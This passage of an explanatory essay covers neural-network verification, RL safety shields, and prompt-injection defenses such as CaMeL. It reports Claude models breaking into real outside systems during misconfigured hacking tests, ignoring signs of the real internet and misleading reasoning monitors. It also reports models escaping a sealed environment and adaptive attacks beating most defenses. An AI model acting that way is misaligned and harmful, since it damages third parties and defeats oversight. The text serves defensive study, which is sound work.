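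We can get tighter bounds by dividing the distances into smaller ranges, a method called *branch and bound*. From 0 to 1 meter, the first ReLU is at most 1 and the second is 0, so the speed is at most 1. From 1 to 1.5 meters, the first is at most 1.5 and the second at least 0. From 1.5 to 2 meters, the first is at most 2 and the second at least 0.5. The speed is at most 1.5 in both cases, which completes the proof.

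Linear bound propagation often needs fewer divisions because it keeps formulas in x instead of plain ranges. Between 1 and 2 meters, the two ReLUs equal x and x − 1, so their difference is exactly 1. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) found in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools were converging on linear bound propagation combined with branch and bound, running on graphics processors. The winning tool solved 2,575 problems in the main track, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples.

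Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 3,618 problems for the following year. These examples show the range of sizes:

| Network's task | Parameters | Inputs that one proof must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Certify that a controlled system stays safe | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state within set limits, described by 2 to 6 numbers |
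| Tell aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements |
| Classify small images with a vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | Every image that differs from a given one by at most 1/255 of the brightness range in each pixel |
| Classify photographs | 138 million | Small changes to a given photograph, affecting from one to all 150,528 input values |

A tool may run out of time on any of these problems, and the largest language models have thousands of times more parameters than the largest network here. But the methods have improved. Some of the aircraft problems originally took days or never finished, and the 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each.

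In the first row, the network supplies the invariant by marking a set of states as safe. The verifier then tries to prove that every state in the set obeys the safety constraint and that no step leads out of the set. For the image classifiers, each proof covers only the neighborhood of one image. It shows that the label doesn't change within that neighborhood, but the label could still be wrong.

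Stating the right property is even harder for language. One set of problems concerns a small network that recognizes when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers a box around the numbers for one sentence and its known paraphrases. A user can ask the question in a wording whose numbers fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

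For a large network, a probabilistic certificate is easier to obtain than an absolute one. NNV, a tool in both competitions, can use *conformal prediction*, a method for turning a random sample into a guarantee about new cases. In a simple version, we choose 999 distances between 0 and 2 meters at random and record the highest speed the network gives. We then choose another distance the same way. Each of the 1,000 speeds is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance that the new one exceeds all the others is at most one in 1,000. We only have to run the network, so its internal complexity hardly matters.

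This guarantee applies to distances chosen in the same way as the sample. Suppose the network gives a speed of 5 whenever x is between 0.7 and 0.7001 meters. A sample of 999 distances has about a 95% chance of missing the fault. But if the robot usually stops 0.7 meters from a shelf, it could encounter the fault every day. Bound propagation can't miss the fault, because its bounds must hold for every distance in the range.

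### Cheaper proofs

AI has sharply reduced the work of building a verifier. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to write vibecheck, the tool that came second in 2026, in two months. An older verifier from the same university came 11th of 13, but it entered fewer than half of the categories.

A verifier may contain errors whether it was written this quickly or by hand. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. It also includes problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, so a tool that reports a proof of the property in one of these problems must have a fault. Kaulen and colleagues hope to eventually require each tool to produce a proof that other software can check.

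With such a check, it wouldn't matter whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof. Lamport defines a formal proof as one detailed enough for a computer to check. If an AI system proposed the invariant for the shelf, a simple program could check the six steps, and a bad proposal would just fail the check. As proofs become easier to find, more of the remaining effort goes into choosing the property and making sure that the model matches the real system, neither of which a proof checker can do.

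### What a proof assumes

The proof about the shelf covers only two robots, so the shelf can still overflow if a worker adds a box by hand, even though the proof contains no mistake. Proofs about neural networks often assume exact arithmetic, while real computers round their results. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. A safety margin can usually cover rounding errors, but a transition missing from the model, such as the worker adding a box, can invalidate the whole result.

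In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes a failure of this kind. In four incidents, its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. Each test asked a model to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

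Anthropic doesn't report a formal proof that the tests were harmless, but the argument for relying on isolation is easy to formalize. It validly infers that if no route leads out of the test environment, no action inside it can affect an outside system. In a model with no such route, even a policy of attacking every reachable machine can't harm outsiders, so it passes the possibilistic test. The same policy fails once the route is added to the model.

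A probability bound has the same weakness if its model gives the missing route a probability of zero. Analysts could include some chance of a misconfiguration, but they shouldn't treat the runs as independent. In one of the four incidents, all four runs of the same test attacked the same real target.

Anthropic blames the models' behavior as well as the misconfiguration. It found that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they were willing to take harmful actions to complete their task. One model stopped when it realized its surroundings were real, but when researchers reran it from earlier points in the test, it usually continued the attack. We therefore can't count on a system to stop when an assumption behind its instructions turns out to be false.

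Defenders of formal methods can reply that a proof at least makes its assumptions explicit. A proof checker rejects any step that relies on an unstated premise, so the proof would have to include "the environment has no internet connection" as an assumption, and someone could test it before each run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks evaluators to verify that configuration before every test and to monitor each run as it happens. It also wants prompts to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if a misconfiguration gives the model internet access.

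"No traffic leaves the test environment" is a safety property, so a monitor can detect any violation as it happens. To prevent harm, the monitor has to block the traffic before it leaves, as a shield would. It should also measure the traffic directly instead of relying on the model's reasoning. Anthropic tested monitors that read the models' reasoning and found that they would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation misled them.

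Explicit assumptions are less helpful when nobody knows how an assumption could fail. Anthropic also mentions a test in which OpenAI's models escaped a sealed environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. Checking the configuration for known faults wouldn't have revealed that route. A monitor on outgoing traffic might still have caught the escape, because it can detect traffic regardless of how it got out.

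## Shields that block possible or probable harm

A shield checks each action a system proposes and replaces any action it doesn't allow. The system behind the shield can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the guarantee comes from the shield and a model of the environment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) designed shields for systems that learn by trial and error. Without a shield, such a system would have to cause some accidents to learn to avoid them.

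A shield can either give the system a list of allowed actions before it chooses or replace a forbidden choice with an allowed one afterward. Replacement also works with a finished system that engineers can't retrain. The shield must then stay permanently, because the system may keep proposing forbidden actions.

### The classical shield

Suppose a model of one corner of the warehouse contains these places and actions. It lists what might happen, without probabilities.

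| Place | Action | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | wait | dock |
| Dock | advance | aisle |
| Aisle | reverse | dock |
| Aisle | advance | landing |
| Landing | reverse | aisle or ramp |
| Landing | advance | ramp |
| Ramp | brake | ramp or collision |
| Ramp | advance | collision |

To build the shield, we first mark "collision" as dangerous. We then mark every place where each available action might lead to something already marked, and repeat this until nothing changes:

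1. The ramp gets a mark, because the brakes may not hold and advancing causes a collision.
2. The landing gets a mark, because even a robot that reverses may slide onto the ramp.
3. The aisle stays unmarked, because a robot there can reverse to the dock. Nothing else changes, so the procedure stops.

The shield allows an action only if none of its possible results is marked. In the aisle, the robot may reverse but not advance, although the nearest collision is three steps away.

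Checking only one step ahead with this rule is enough to keep the robot safe forever. Any place without an allowed action is marked, so the robot can always stay in unmarked places.

The shield also never interferes with a policy that already passes the possibilistic test. It blocks an action only if the action might lead to a marked place, where a collision is possible whatever the robot does next. Any policy that could take such an action on a trip it can actually make could therefore cause a collision, so it fails the test.

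Both guarantees are relative to the model. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-liter hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve adds between one and two liters a second, users draw off between zero and one, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. When the tank holds more than 93 liters, the shield stops the controller from opening the valve, because three seconds could add six liters. It does so even if someone is running a bath and opening the valve would do no harm, because the model is a sound overapproximation and includes the case where nobody draws any water.

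If the tank does something that the model rules out, the guarantee no longer holds. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield then allows every action, since it only has to work in environments that match the model. Engineers can at least detect when this happens and trigger a fallback. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a drone brake or land when it enters a state from which its shield can't guarantee safety.

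### When every action carries some risk

Suppose that on any move, there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the robot's steering fails and sends it into a person. Every move could then cause a collision, so the classical shield allows the robot only to wait. If a forklift could also hit the robot while it waits, every place gets a mark and no shield exists.

Könighofer and colleagues measured a milder version of this problem. A simulated drone had to deliver a package without hitting a building, and in each cell of the map the wind had a 5% chance of pushing it off course. A shield that allowed no risk sent the drone on a long detour around the buildings. Shields that allowed a risk of 3% or 5% within the next 20 steps let it fly between them. With either of these shields, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with the zero-risk shield or no shield.

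The 20-step limit matters because small risks accumulate. A shield without a limit would reject every action, so it would be no more useful than the classical one. Könighofer and colleagues suggest basing the limit on the length of the mission or the battery life.

### Comparing each action with the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, avoid running out of actions by comparing each action with the safest one available. Let the risk of an action be the probability of ever reaching a bad state if the system takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. A *delta-shield* allows an action if

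δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (lowest risk of any action available here)

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and if δ is 0, it blocks nothing. At δ = 0.5, it allows an action with up to twice the lowest risk. The safest action always passes, so the system always has something to do, even in a state where every action is dangerous.

Jansen and colleagues tested delta-shields in the game Pac-Man and in a simulated warehouse. The shielded systems broke the safety rules less often, performed better and needed far fewer rounds of practice. Leaving out details that don't affect safety, such as which coins Pac-Man has already collected, made the models at least ten orders of magnitude smaller.

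However, if the robot has an action with zero risk, such as waiting at its charging point, then any δ above 0 blocks every action with a positive risk, just as the classical shield does. A variant avoids this by allowing any action whose risk exceeds the lowest by no more than a fixed *amount*.

Neither version limits the total risk. In an example adapted from Heck and colleagues, a warehouse robot passes two crossings and then goes down a ramp. At each crossing, it can wait safely or cut across. Cutting across carries a 10% chance of a collision each time, and the ramp carries an unavoidable 10% chance.

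| Crossings where the robot cuts across | Probability of a collision |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| One | 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 |
| Both | 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 |

At the first crossing, waiting has a risk of 0.1 and cutting across has a risk of 0.19, assuming the robot is careful afterward. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows the robot to cut across because 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.095, which is less than 0.1. The numbers are the same at the second crossing, so the shield allows the robot to cut across again, which brings the total risk to 0.271. Heck and colleagues state the example with a limit of 0.1, which the robot can meet only by waiting twice. A limit of 0.2 shows the fault more clearly, because cutting across at either crossing is then acceptable but cutting across at both is not.

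A fixed threshold for each action has the same fault. A threshold of 0.2 would also let the robot cut across twice, since the risk is 0.19 each time. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own shields but accept it, because the alternative is to block an action because of earlier risks that did no harm. Their reason resembles Huemer's complaint that one jury's standard of proof shouldn't depend on its previous verdicts. Thresholds for single actions are still in use. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a software toolkit and tests it with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 on a robot that must not slip into lava. Both thresholds left only a few violations during training. That may be good enough in a simulation, but the owner can't tell from the threshold how large the total risk is.

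### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

A shield with memory could solve the problem of the two crossings. With a limit of 0.2, it would let the robot cut across the second crossing only if it had waited at the first. For a robot that never randomizes, this rule keeps the total risk within the limit and allows every policy that stays within that limit.

Heck and colleagues prove that memory isn't always enough. Suppose a robot enters the north aisle or the south aisle with equal probability. In either aisle it can wait, which is safe, or advance, which is certain to injure someone. The limit on the probability of injury is 0.5, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, though no real owner would accept it.

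| Robot's plan | Probability of injury | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in both aisles | 0 | yes |
| Advance only in the north aisle | 0.5 | yes |
| Advance only in the south aisle | 0.5 | yes |
| Advance in both aisles | 1 | no |

A fully permissive shield must not interfere with the first three plans. Suppose the robot arrives in the north aisle and proposes to advance. It may be following the plan to advance only there, which the shield must allow. But a robot that plans to advance in both aisles would have the same history and make the same proposal, so the shield must let that robot advance too. The same reasoning applies in the south aisle. The shield therefore never interferes with the plan to advance in both aisles, and someone is certain to get hurt.

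A longer memory wouldn't help, because the two plans differ only in an aisle that the robot didn't enter on this trip. Whether an action is acceptable depends on what the robot *would have done* if chance had sent it the other way. Unlike the marksman, who could shoot both skiers, the robot can never take both harmful actions on the same trip. The shield still has to evaluate them together, because the limit applies to all possible trips at once.

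The result holds for every limit above 0 and below 1. For a limit of 0.1, we can add an earlier step that sends the robot to the two aisles with probability 0.2 and straight to the dock otherwise. The total risk is then at most 0.1 exactly when the risk in the aisles is at most 0.5. The problem does not arise at a limit of 0, because advancing in either aisle already exceeds the limit. Risks of zero add up to zero, so the classical shield can check each action without information about the rest of the plan.

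Engineers can still enforce a probabilistic limit without blocking acceptable policies if they can inspect the whole policy. They can use a model checker to calculate its total risk before the robot moves, and reject only the plan to advance in both aisles. The difficulty identified by the theorem arises when a shield has to work with any policy and receives only one proposal at a time. These same properties make shields attractive for large neural networks and for systems whose policies keep changing as they learn.

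### Assuming the best or the worst about the other branches

The shield has no information about the branches that the robot didn't take, so it has to assume how the robot would have acted in them. Heck and colleagues' *optimistic* shield assumes that the robot would have acted as safely as possible, while their *pessimistic* shield assumes that it would have acted as dangerously as possible.

The optimistic shield keeps a running total of added risk. At each step, it calculates how much the robot's choice raises the risk above the lowest achievable level, multiplies this by the probability of having reached that point, and adds the result to the total. The total may not exceed the limit minus the lowest achievable risk at the start. At the two crossings, with a limit of 0.2, the maximum total is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Cutting across the first crossing adds 0.09, which is acceptable. Cutting across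 the second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 and bring the total to 0.171, so the shield blocks it.

The pessimistic shield instead starts from the robot's worst-case risk, 0.271. The robot has to lower this by at least 0.071 before the shield allows anything but the safest choice. Waiting at the first crossing lowers it by 0.081, so the robot may then cut across the second. It may never cut across the first, even if it intends to wait at the second, because the shield has no evidence of that intention.

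In the two aisles, the optimistic shield lets the robot advance in either one, since each adds only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The total risk can therefore reach 1, twice the limit. The pessimistic shield makes the robot wait in both aisles, which keeps the risk at 0. Heck and colleagues prove more generally that the optimistic shield never blocks a policy that meets the limit but allows some that exceed it. The pessimistic shield always enforces the limit but blocks some policies that meet it.

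A *saturated* shield is a compromise that enforces the limit but couldn't allow any additional policy without breaking it. One saturated shield lets the robot advance in the north aisle and makes it wait in the south, and another does the opposite. A third lets it advance with a probability of up to 0.3 in the north and 0.7 in the south, for a total of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. At least one saturated shield always exists, and usually there are many.

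Choosing among them isn't purely technical, because if different people work in the two aisles, the choice determines who bears the risk. A limit on total risk doesn't determine how that risk is divided.

Heck and colleagues have no method for calculating a saturated shield directly, but they can approach one step by step. They start with a shield that allows only the safest choices and go through a log of choices the system has proposed. They add each choice to the allowed set if the most dangerous policy the shield would then permit still meets the limit. The order of the log affects which choices the shield ends up allowing. If the first entry is a robot advancing in the north aisle, the shield allows that and must later refuse the same choice in the south aisle.

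The shield can also build up its allowed set while the system runs, but it must add choices only at the end of a trip. If it added them immediately, then on a trip to the north aisle it would allow advancing there, because doing so fits within the limit. On a trip to the south aisle, starting from the same initial shield, it would do the same. Each decision would look correct, but together they would make the probability of injury 1.

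### What the experiments found

Heck and colleagues compared these shields on four simulated tasks: crossing a slippery corridor, two versions of delivering packages by drone, and managing a device's power before its battery runs out. They ran each task with three limits and three agents. A greedy agent ignored safety, a timid one preferred safe choices, and a third chose at random. The table gives results for the greedy agent on two tasks. "Left alone" is the share of its choices that the shield didn't change.

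| Shield | Larger drone task, limit 20%: risk | Left alone | Battery task, limit 5%: risk | Left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 100% | 47.9% | 100% |
| Classical | 0% | 16% | 0% | 77% |
| Delta-shield, fixed amount | 13.9% | 92% | 47.9% | about 100% |
| Optimistic | 58.6% | 97% | 16.1% | about 100% |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 16% | 0% | 77% |
| Built from a log | 20.0% | 74% | 5.0% | 85% |
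| Built while running | 19.7% | 73% | 4.7% | 84% |

In the drone task, the delta-shield meets the limit and interferes least. In the battery task it does nothing useful, even when the limit is 1%. An owner couldn't have predicted either result without calculating the total risk separately. The pessimistic shield has a guarantee but hardly improves on the classical one. The shields built step by step meet the limit in both tasks and interfere less often than the classical shield, especially in the drone task.

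These shields need data on the agent they guard. Most came close to their final performance after about 40,000 steps. With the random agent in the smaller drone task, however, a shield built from a million steps interfered as often as the classical one. This is probably because it allows a risky choice only after a history it has already recorded, and a random agent seldom repeats a history. A version that doesn't use history did better in that case, leaving 81% of choices alone at a limit of 20%, compared with 72% for the other two. Even the slowest shield checked about 700 choices a second, so speed wasn't a problem.

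The table also shows that the greedy agent used almost all of its allowed risk. When the limit was 20%, its risk was 20.0%. An owner should therefore set the limit at a level of harm that would be acceptable in practice, because the actual risk may not fall well below it. Heck and colleagues measured how often each shield interfered but not how well the agent did its job, so the figures don't show how many packages arrived.

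### A risk budget that the agent divides in advance

Another way around the theorem is to make the agent reveal more of its plan. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a number q to each state, which is the largest probability of harm that the agent may still incur from there. At the start, q equals the limit. With each action, and before chance determines the result, the agent has to assign a new budget q(s′) to every state s′ that might come next. The shield enforces two rules:

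- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the states, must be at most q. For a single action a in state s, this means that Σ P(s′ | s, a) × q(s′) ≤ q.
- Each new budget must be at least the lowest achievable risk in that state. For a bad state this is 1, because the harm has already happened.

The first rule keeps the average budget over all possible trips from rising above the original limit. Every trip that reaches a bad state has a budget of 1 when it gets there, and no budget is below 0, so the probability of reaching a bad state can't exceed the limit. The second rule also ensures that the agent always has an action within its budget.

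The robot approaches the two crossings with a budget of 0.2. If it cuts across the first, it must assign a budget of 1 to the collision, which has a probability of 0.1. It can then assign at most (0.2 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 0.111, to the state where it gets across safely. Cutting across the second crossing requires a budget of 0.19, so the robot has to wait there. If it waits at the first crossing instead, it keeps the full 0.2 and can cut across the second.

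In the two-aisle case, the robot must divide its budget of 0.5 before it knows which aisle it will end up in. It can assign 1 to the north aisle and 0 to the south, or the reverse, and each division allows one of the two risky plans that meet the limit. Advancing in both aisles would require a budget of 1 in each, for an average of 1, so the shield rejects that plan. The shield therefore enforces the limit while allowing every plan that meets it.

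This doesn't contradict Heck and colleagues' theorem, which covers shields that receive only the robot's history and its proposed choice. A robot that assigns a budget of 1 to the north aisle also commits itself to waiting in the south, and an ordinary shield doesn't receive that information.

The larger state helps the agent as well as the shield. In the original model, the north aisle is a single state, so an agent that considers only its current state must always act the same way there. With budgets, "north aisle with budget 1" and "north aisle with budget 0" are different states, and the agent can learn to advance in one and wait in the other. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the best policy in the enlarged model earns as much reward as any policy that meets the limit, if the shield uses the exact lowest risks.

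### Why random choices help

Their agent can also choose actions at random, which lets it use budget that would otherwise be left over. After cutting across the first crossing, the robot has a budget of about 0.111, and waiting at the second uses only 0.1. Without randomizing, it would have to wait, for a total risk of 0.19, and leave the last 0.01 of its total budget unused. Cutting across the second crossing with a probability of about 12% raises the total risk to exactly 0.2.

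The gain can be much larger. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives an example with a limit of 0.5 on expected cost. The best policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and its expected cost and expected reward are both 0.5. A classical shield would block the costly action altogether. So would a budget applied to each trip separately, because any trip that includes that action exceeds the limit.

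A limit on the probability of harm can allow a robot to toss a coin and then knowingly do something dangerous, which its owner may dislike. In the two aisles, a robot allowed a 0.5 probability of injury in each could advance half the time, even though advancing would be certain to injure someone. The limit permits this because it doesn't distinguish an accident from an injury that the robot could foresee. If the owner wants to rule out foreseeable injuries, the specification needs an additional rule, such as a cap on the risk of any single action.

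### What the budget costs

The agent has to learn to divide its budget as well as to do its task, so engineers can't simply attach this kind of shield to a finished system. Learning can also take longer. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained agents with limits between 0.001 and 0.05 on six simulated tasks, the largest of which was a version of Pac-Man with over 100,000 states. The shielded agents met the limit throughout training. In most tasks they learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded agent. The gap was much wider in a bridge-crossing task, because the unshielded agent headed straight for the goal despite the lava. Agents trained with two standard methods that penalize or constrain unsafe behavior also seemed to learn the safety rule, but neither method produced a high-reward policy in every task.

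Any error in calculating the lowest risks must also be an overestimate. The usual method starts from zero and raises its estimates gradually, so if it stops early, the estimates are too low. A budget that looks sufficient may then be too small for any policy to stay within. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a method that also gives upper bounds, and they build the shield from those.

The budget also depends on the exact transition probabilities, while the classical shield, like the possibilistic test, depends only on which transitions are possible. Suppose that cutting across a crossing causes a collision 20% of the time, not the assumed 10%. The budget shield lets a robot cut across once because it calculates the risk as 0.19, but the actual risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28, which is above the limit of 0.2. The shield would keep approving this because it never compares the assumed probabilities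 with what actually happens. PROSH learns its cost estimates from experience, and its guarantee depends on how accurate those estimates are.

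## Adversaries and optimizers that search for rare failures

The probabilities in a shield's model describe accidents and assume that nobody is trying to cause one. If someone is, a low failure rate can be very misleading. This is the basis of the strongest argument for possibilistic tests:

1. A measured failure rate is the share of failures among inputs from some distribution.
2. An attacker doesn't draw inputs from that distribution but searches for inputs that cause failures. A system that optimizes a flawed goal likewise searches for whatever scores well, including actions that score well only because of the flaw.
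3. If a failure is possible, a good enough search will find it.
4. Therefore a failure that is rare in testing may be common in use, and only a test that rules out every possible failure gives real protection.

Suppose the warehouse robot reads the labels on boxes, and one label in a million makes it drive at full speed. This rarely happens if labels arrive at random, but someone who knows the label can print it on every box and make it happen every time.

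Premise 1 is true by definition, however large the test. Premise 2 can hold without bad intentions. Suppose route-planning software compares 10,000 routes, and an error in its map hides a staircase on ten of them. A route chosen at random has a 0.1% chance of including the stairs. But if the stairs are a shortcut, those ten routes look like the fastest, and the software picks one of them every time.

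Premise 3 is weaker, because a possible failure can be very hard to find. A lock with six digits has a million combinations, so someone guessing blindly needs about 500,000 tries on average. If each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit, 60 tries are enough. Both locks open for one combination in a million, so the length of a search depends on how much an attacker learns from each failed attempt as well as on the failure rate.

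The conclusion also goes further than the premises. They show that a test shouldn't average over inputs that an attacker can choose, but they don't show that the remaining probability of harm has to be zero. Cryptographers keep these two points apart. As Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, explain, formal definitions of security typically cover all possible attackers within certain limits on computing power. Such definitions still accept a tiny chance that an attacker guesses the key. A similar standard for AI would be:

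for every attacker who makes at most k attempts, Pr(harm) ≤ λ

This requirement is possibilistic about what the attacker chooses and probabilistic about everything else. An ordinary language model gives every string a positive probability, so it can't meet the requirement with λ = 0, but it might with a small λ. Emde and colleagues' certificate has this form, because it limits the probability of each forbidden response for every prompt.

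### Limited budgets and better defenses

*Prompt injection* is the main practical test of the argument. An AI agent that reads emails or web pages may come across instructions that its user didn't write. An agent that follows them might send private data to a stranger or delete files.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defenses against prompt injection and *jailbreaks*, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules. Most of the defenses were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks, but those tests used fixed collections of attacks or weak automated searches. When attackers adapted to each defense, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. This is strong evidence for premise 3, at least for these defenses.

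One reply is that real attackers have limited budgets. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) measured how much an attacker's budget matters by using AI models to attack other models in 100 simulated tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack by three weaker Gemini models that had 150 attempts per task. When Gemini 4 Argon was also the attacker, the target resisted in 87 tasks, and in only 66 when the attacker had up to 320 attempts. Kurakin and colleagues turned off the defenses outside the model and mostly gave the attackers harmless goals, so these figures don't measure how often attacks succeed against Google's products. But the same model failed in 0%, 13% or 34% of tasks, depending on which model attacked it and how many attempts the attacker had.

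More attempts don't always lead to success, however. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites figures for Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.5, in which the attack success rate rose from 4.7% after one attempt to 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last figure would be over 99%. Some situations are probably much harder to attack than others, so limiting attempts gives some protection. But the limit has to count all of an attacker's attempts, including any practice on another copy of the model.

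Another reply is that defenses improve. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time its testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, though every system they tested remained vulnerable. Kurakin and colleagues also found a large improvement between Gemini 3.6 Flash, which resisted their strongest attacker in only one task, and Gemini 4 Argon. But the model that resisted best was also the best attacker, so progress in AI helps attackers as well as defenders.

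These replies show that a rare failure doesn't have to become common. But a simple failure rate is still inadequate, because a rate measured against last year's attackers may not hold against this year's. A company that reports a failure rate should state how strong the attacker was, how many attempts it had and when the test took place.

### Defenses that recognize attacks

Many defenses try to recognize hostile instructions or train the model to ignore them. PIGuard, for example, is a small neural network that classifies incoming text as safe or unsafe. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that PIGuard blocked every attack in a fixed collection when it protected an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, but that 28% of attacks got through when an automated attacker could revise its text after seeing which attempts succeeded. Nasr and colleagues reached 71% in a different setup with a stronger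 attacker. A stricter detector would block more attacks but also more harmless text.

The table compares PIGuard with three other defenses. Spotlighting marks text from outsiders, and MetaSecAlign trains the model to ignore instructions in that text. Progent checks each action against a list of rules.

| Defense | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
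| Spotlighting | about 1% | over 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard | 0% | 28% | Ma and colleagues |
| Progent | 4.2% | 2.6% | Narisetty and colleagues |

The rows come from different tests, so only the change within each row is informative. The increase is sometimes smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful fixed and adaptive attacks on each of several defenses for one small model. The average success rate rises from 21.7% for fixed attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones.

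Progent did better, perhaps because an attacker can't get past a fixed rule just by rewording a request. But Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that develops security tools, tried only one handwritten adaptive attack on one small model. They acknowledge that their low figure may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defense. *RAISED* (2026), which tests another defense, similarly concludes that a failed search "is not evidence of adaptive robustness." Its automated search found almost nothing to improve on, and the paper leaves those runs out of its results.

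### Designs that make a data flow impossible

Engineers can limit what an attack could achieve instead of trying to recognize it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be "impossible" for that text to trigger any action with harmful side effects. This is a possibilistic standard for actions, and it doesn't require the language model to be reliable.

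The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose the warehouse owner tells an agent, "Find the delivery date in the supplier's email and put it in my calendar." CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. A planning model reads the owner's request, but not the email, and writes a short program: open the email, extract the date, add it to the calendar.
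2. A second model reads the email and returns a date. It has no access to tools, so it can't send or delete anything.
3. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan and records where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks a security policy, such as a rule against sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

If the email contains an instruction to forward the customer list, the second model may be completely fooled, but the plan has no step that forwards anything.

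*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) states the guarantee formally. The system's actions must follow a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, and the policy must apply to every action. Untrusted data may determine which branch of the plan the system takes but can't add a branch. Like a classical shield, the design assumes the model could produce any output and relies on a simpler component to prevent the harm.

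This protection has moderate drawbacks. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks, while under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system. No attack of the kind CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded, but CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens. In their own experiment, Progent reduced the share of completed tasks much more, from 45% to 27%.

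*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a guarantee for a simpler design, in which the agent has permanently lost every tool that an attacker could misuse by the time it first reads untrusted text. The proof compares this agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. An attacker can learn private information from the real agent only if they could also learn it from the imaginary one. So if an assistant's job is to send its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, sending the calendar doesn't count as a leak, but adding a password reset code does.

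The proof, which a computer has checked, assumes that each hostile instruction triggers only one action and that the times at which the model obeys are fixed in advance. The drawback is that an agent that loses its email tool can't reply to the message it has just read. Dongol also points out that a monitor that blocks every action would satisfy the definition.

A proof about a design doesn't automatically apply to the software that implements it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) narrows this gap by presenting an agent system with computer-checked security proofs about the running program itself.

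### What CaMeL leaves uncovered

CaMeL restricts actions, so a hostile email can still cause other kinds of harm:

| Possible result of a hostile email | Does CaMeL prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The agent takes an action outside the plan | Yes |
| A planned message sends private data to the wrong person | Only if the policy forbids it |
| The calendar shows a false delivery date | No |
| The owner receives a misleading summary | No |
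| Information leaks indirectly, for example through an error that the email triggers | Not always |

Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers demonstrated two such indirect leaks themselves. The guarantee also fails if the owner pastes a stranger's text into a request, because CaMeL then treats that text as trusted.

Some tasks don't fit the design. If the owner says, "Do whatever the supplier's email asks," nobody can write the plan before reading the email. Ma and colleagues found that attacks on existing defenses succeeded much more often with open-ended requests like this than with fully specified ones. The system can ask the owner to approve each action, but people who must approve many actions may stop reading them carefully.

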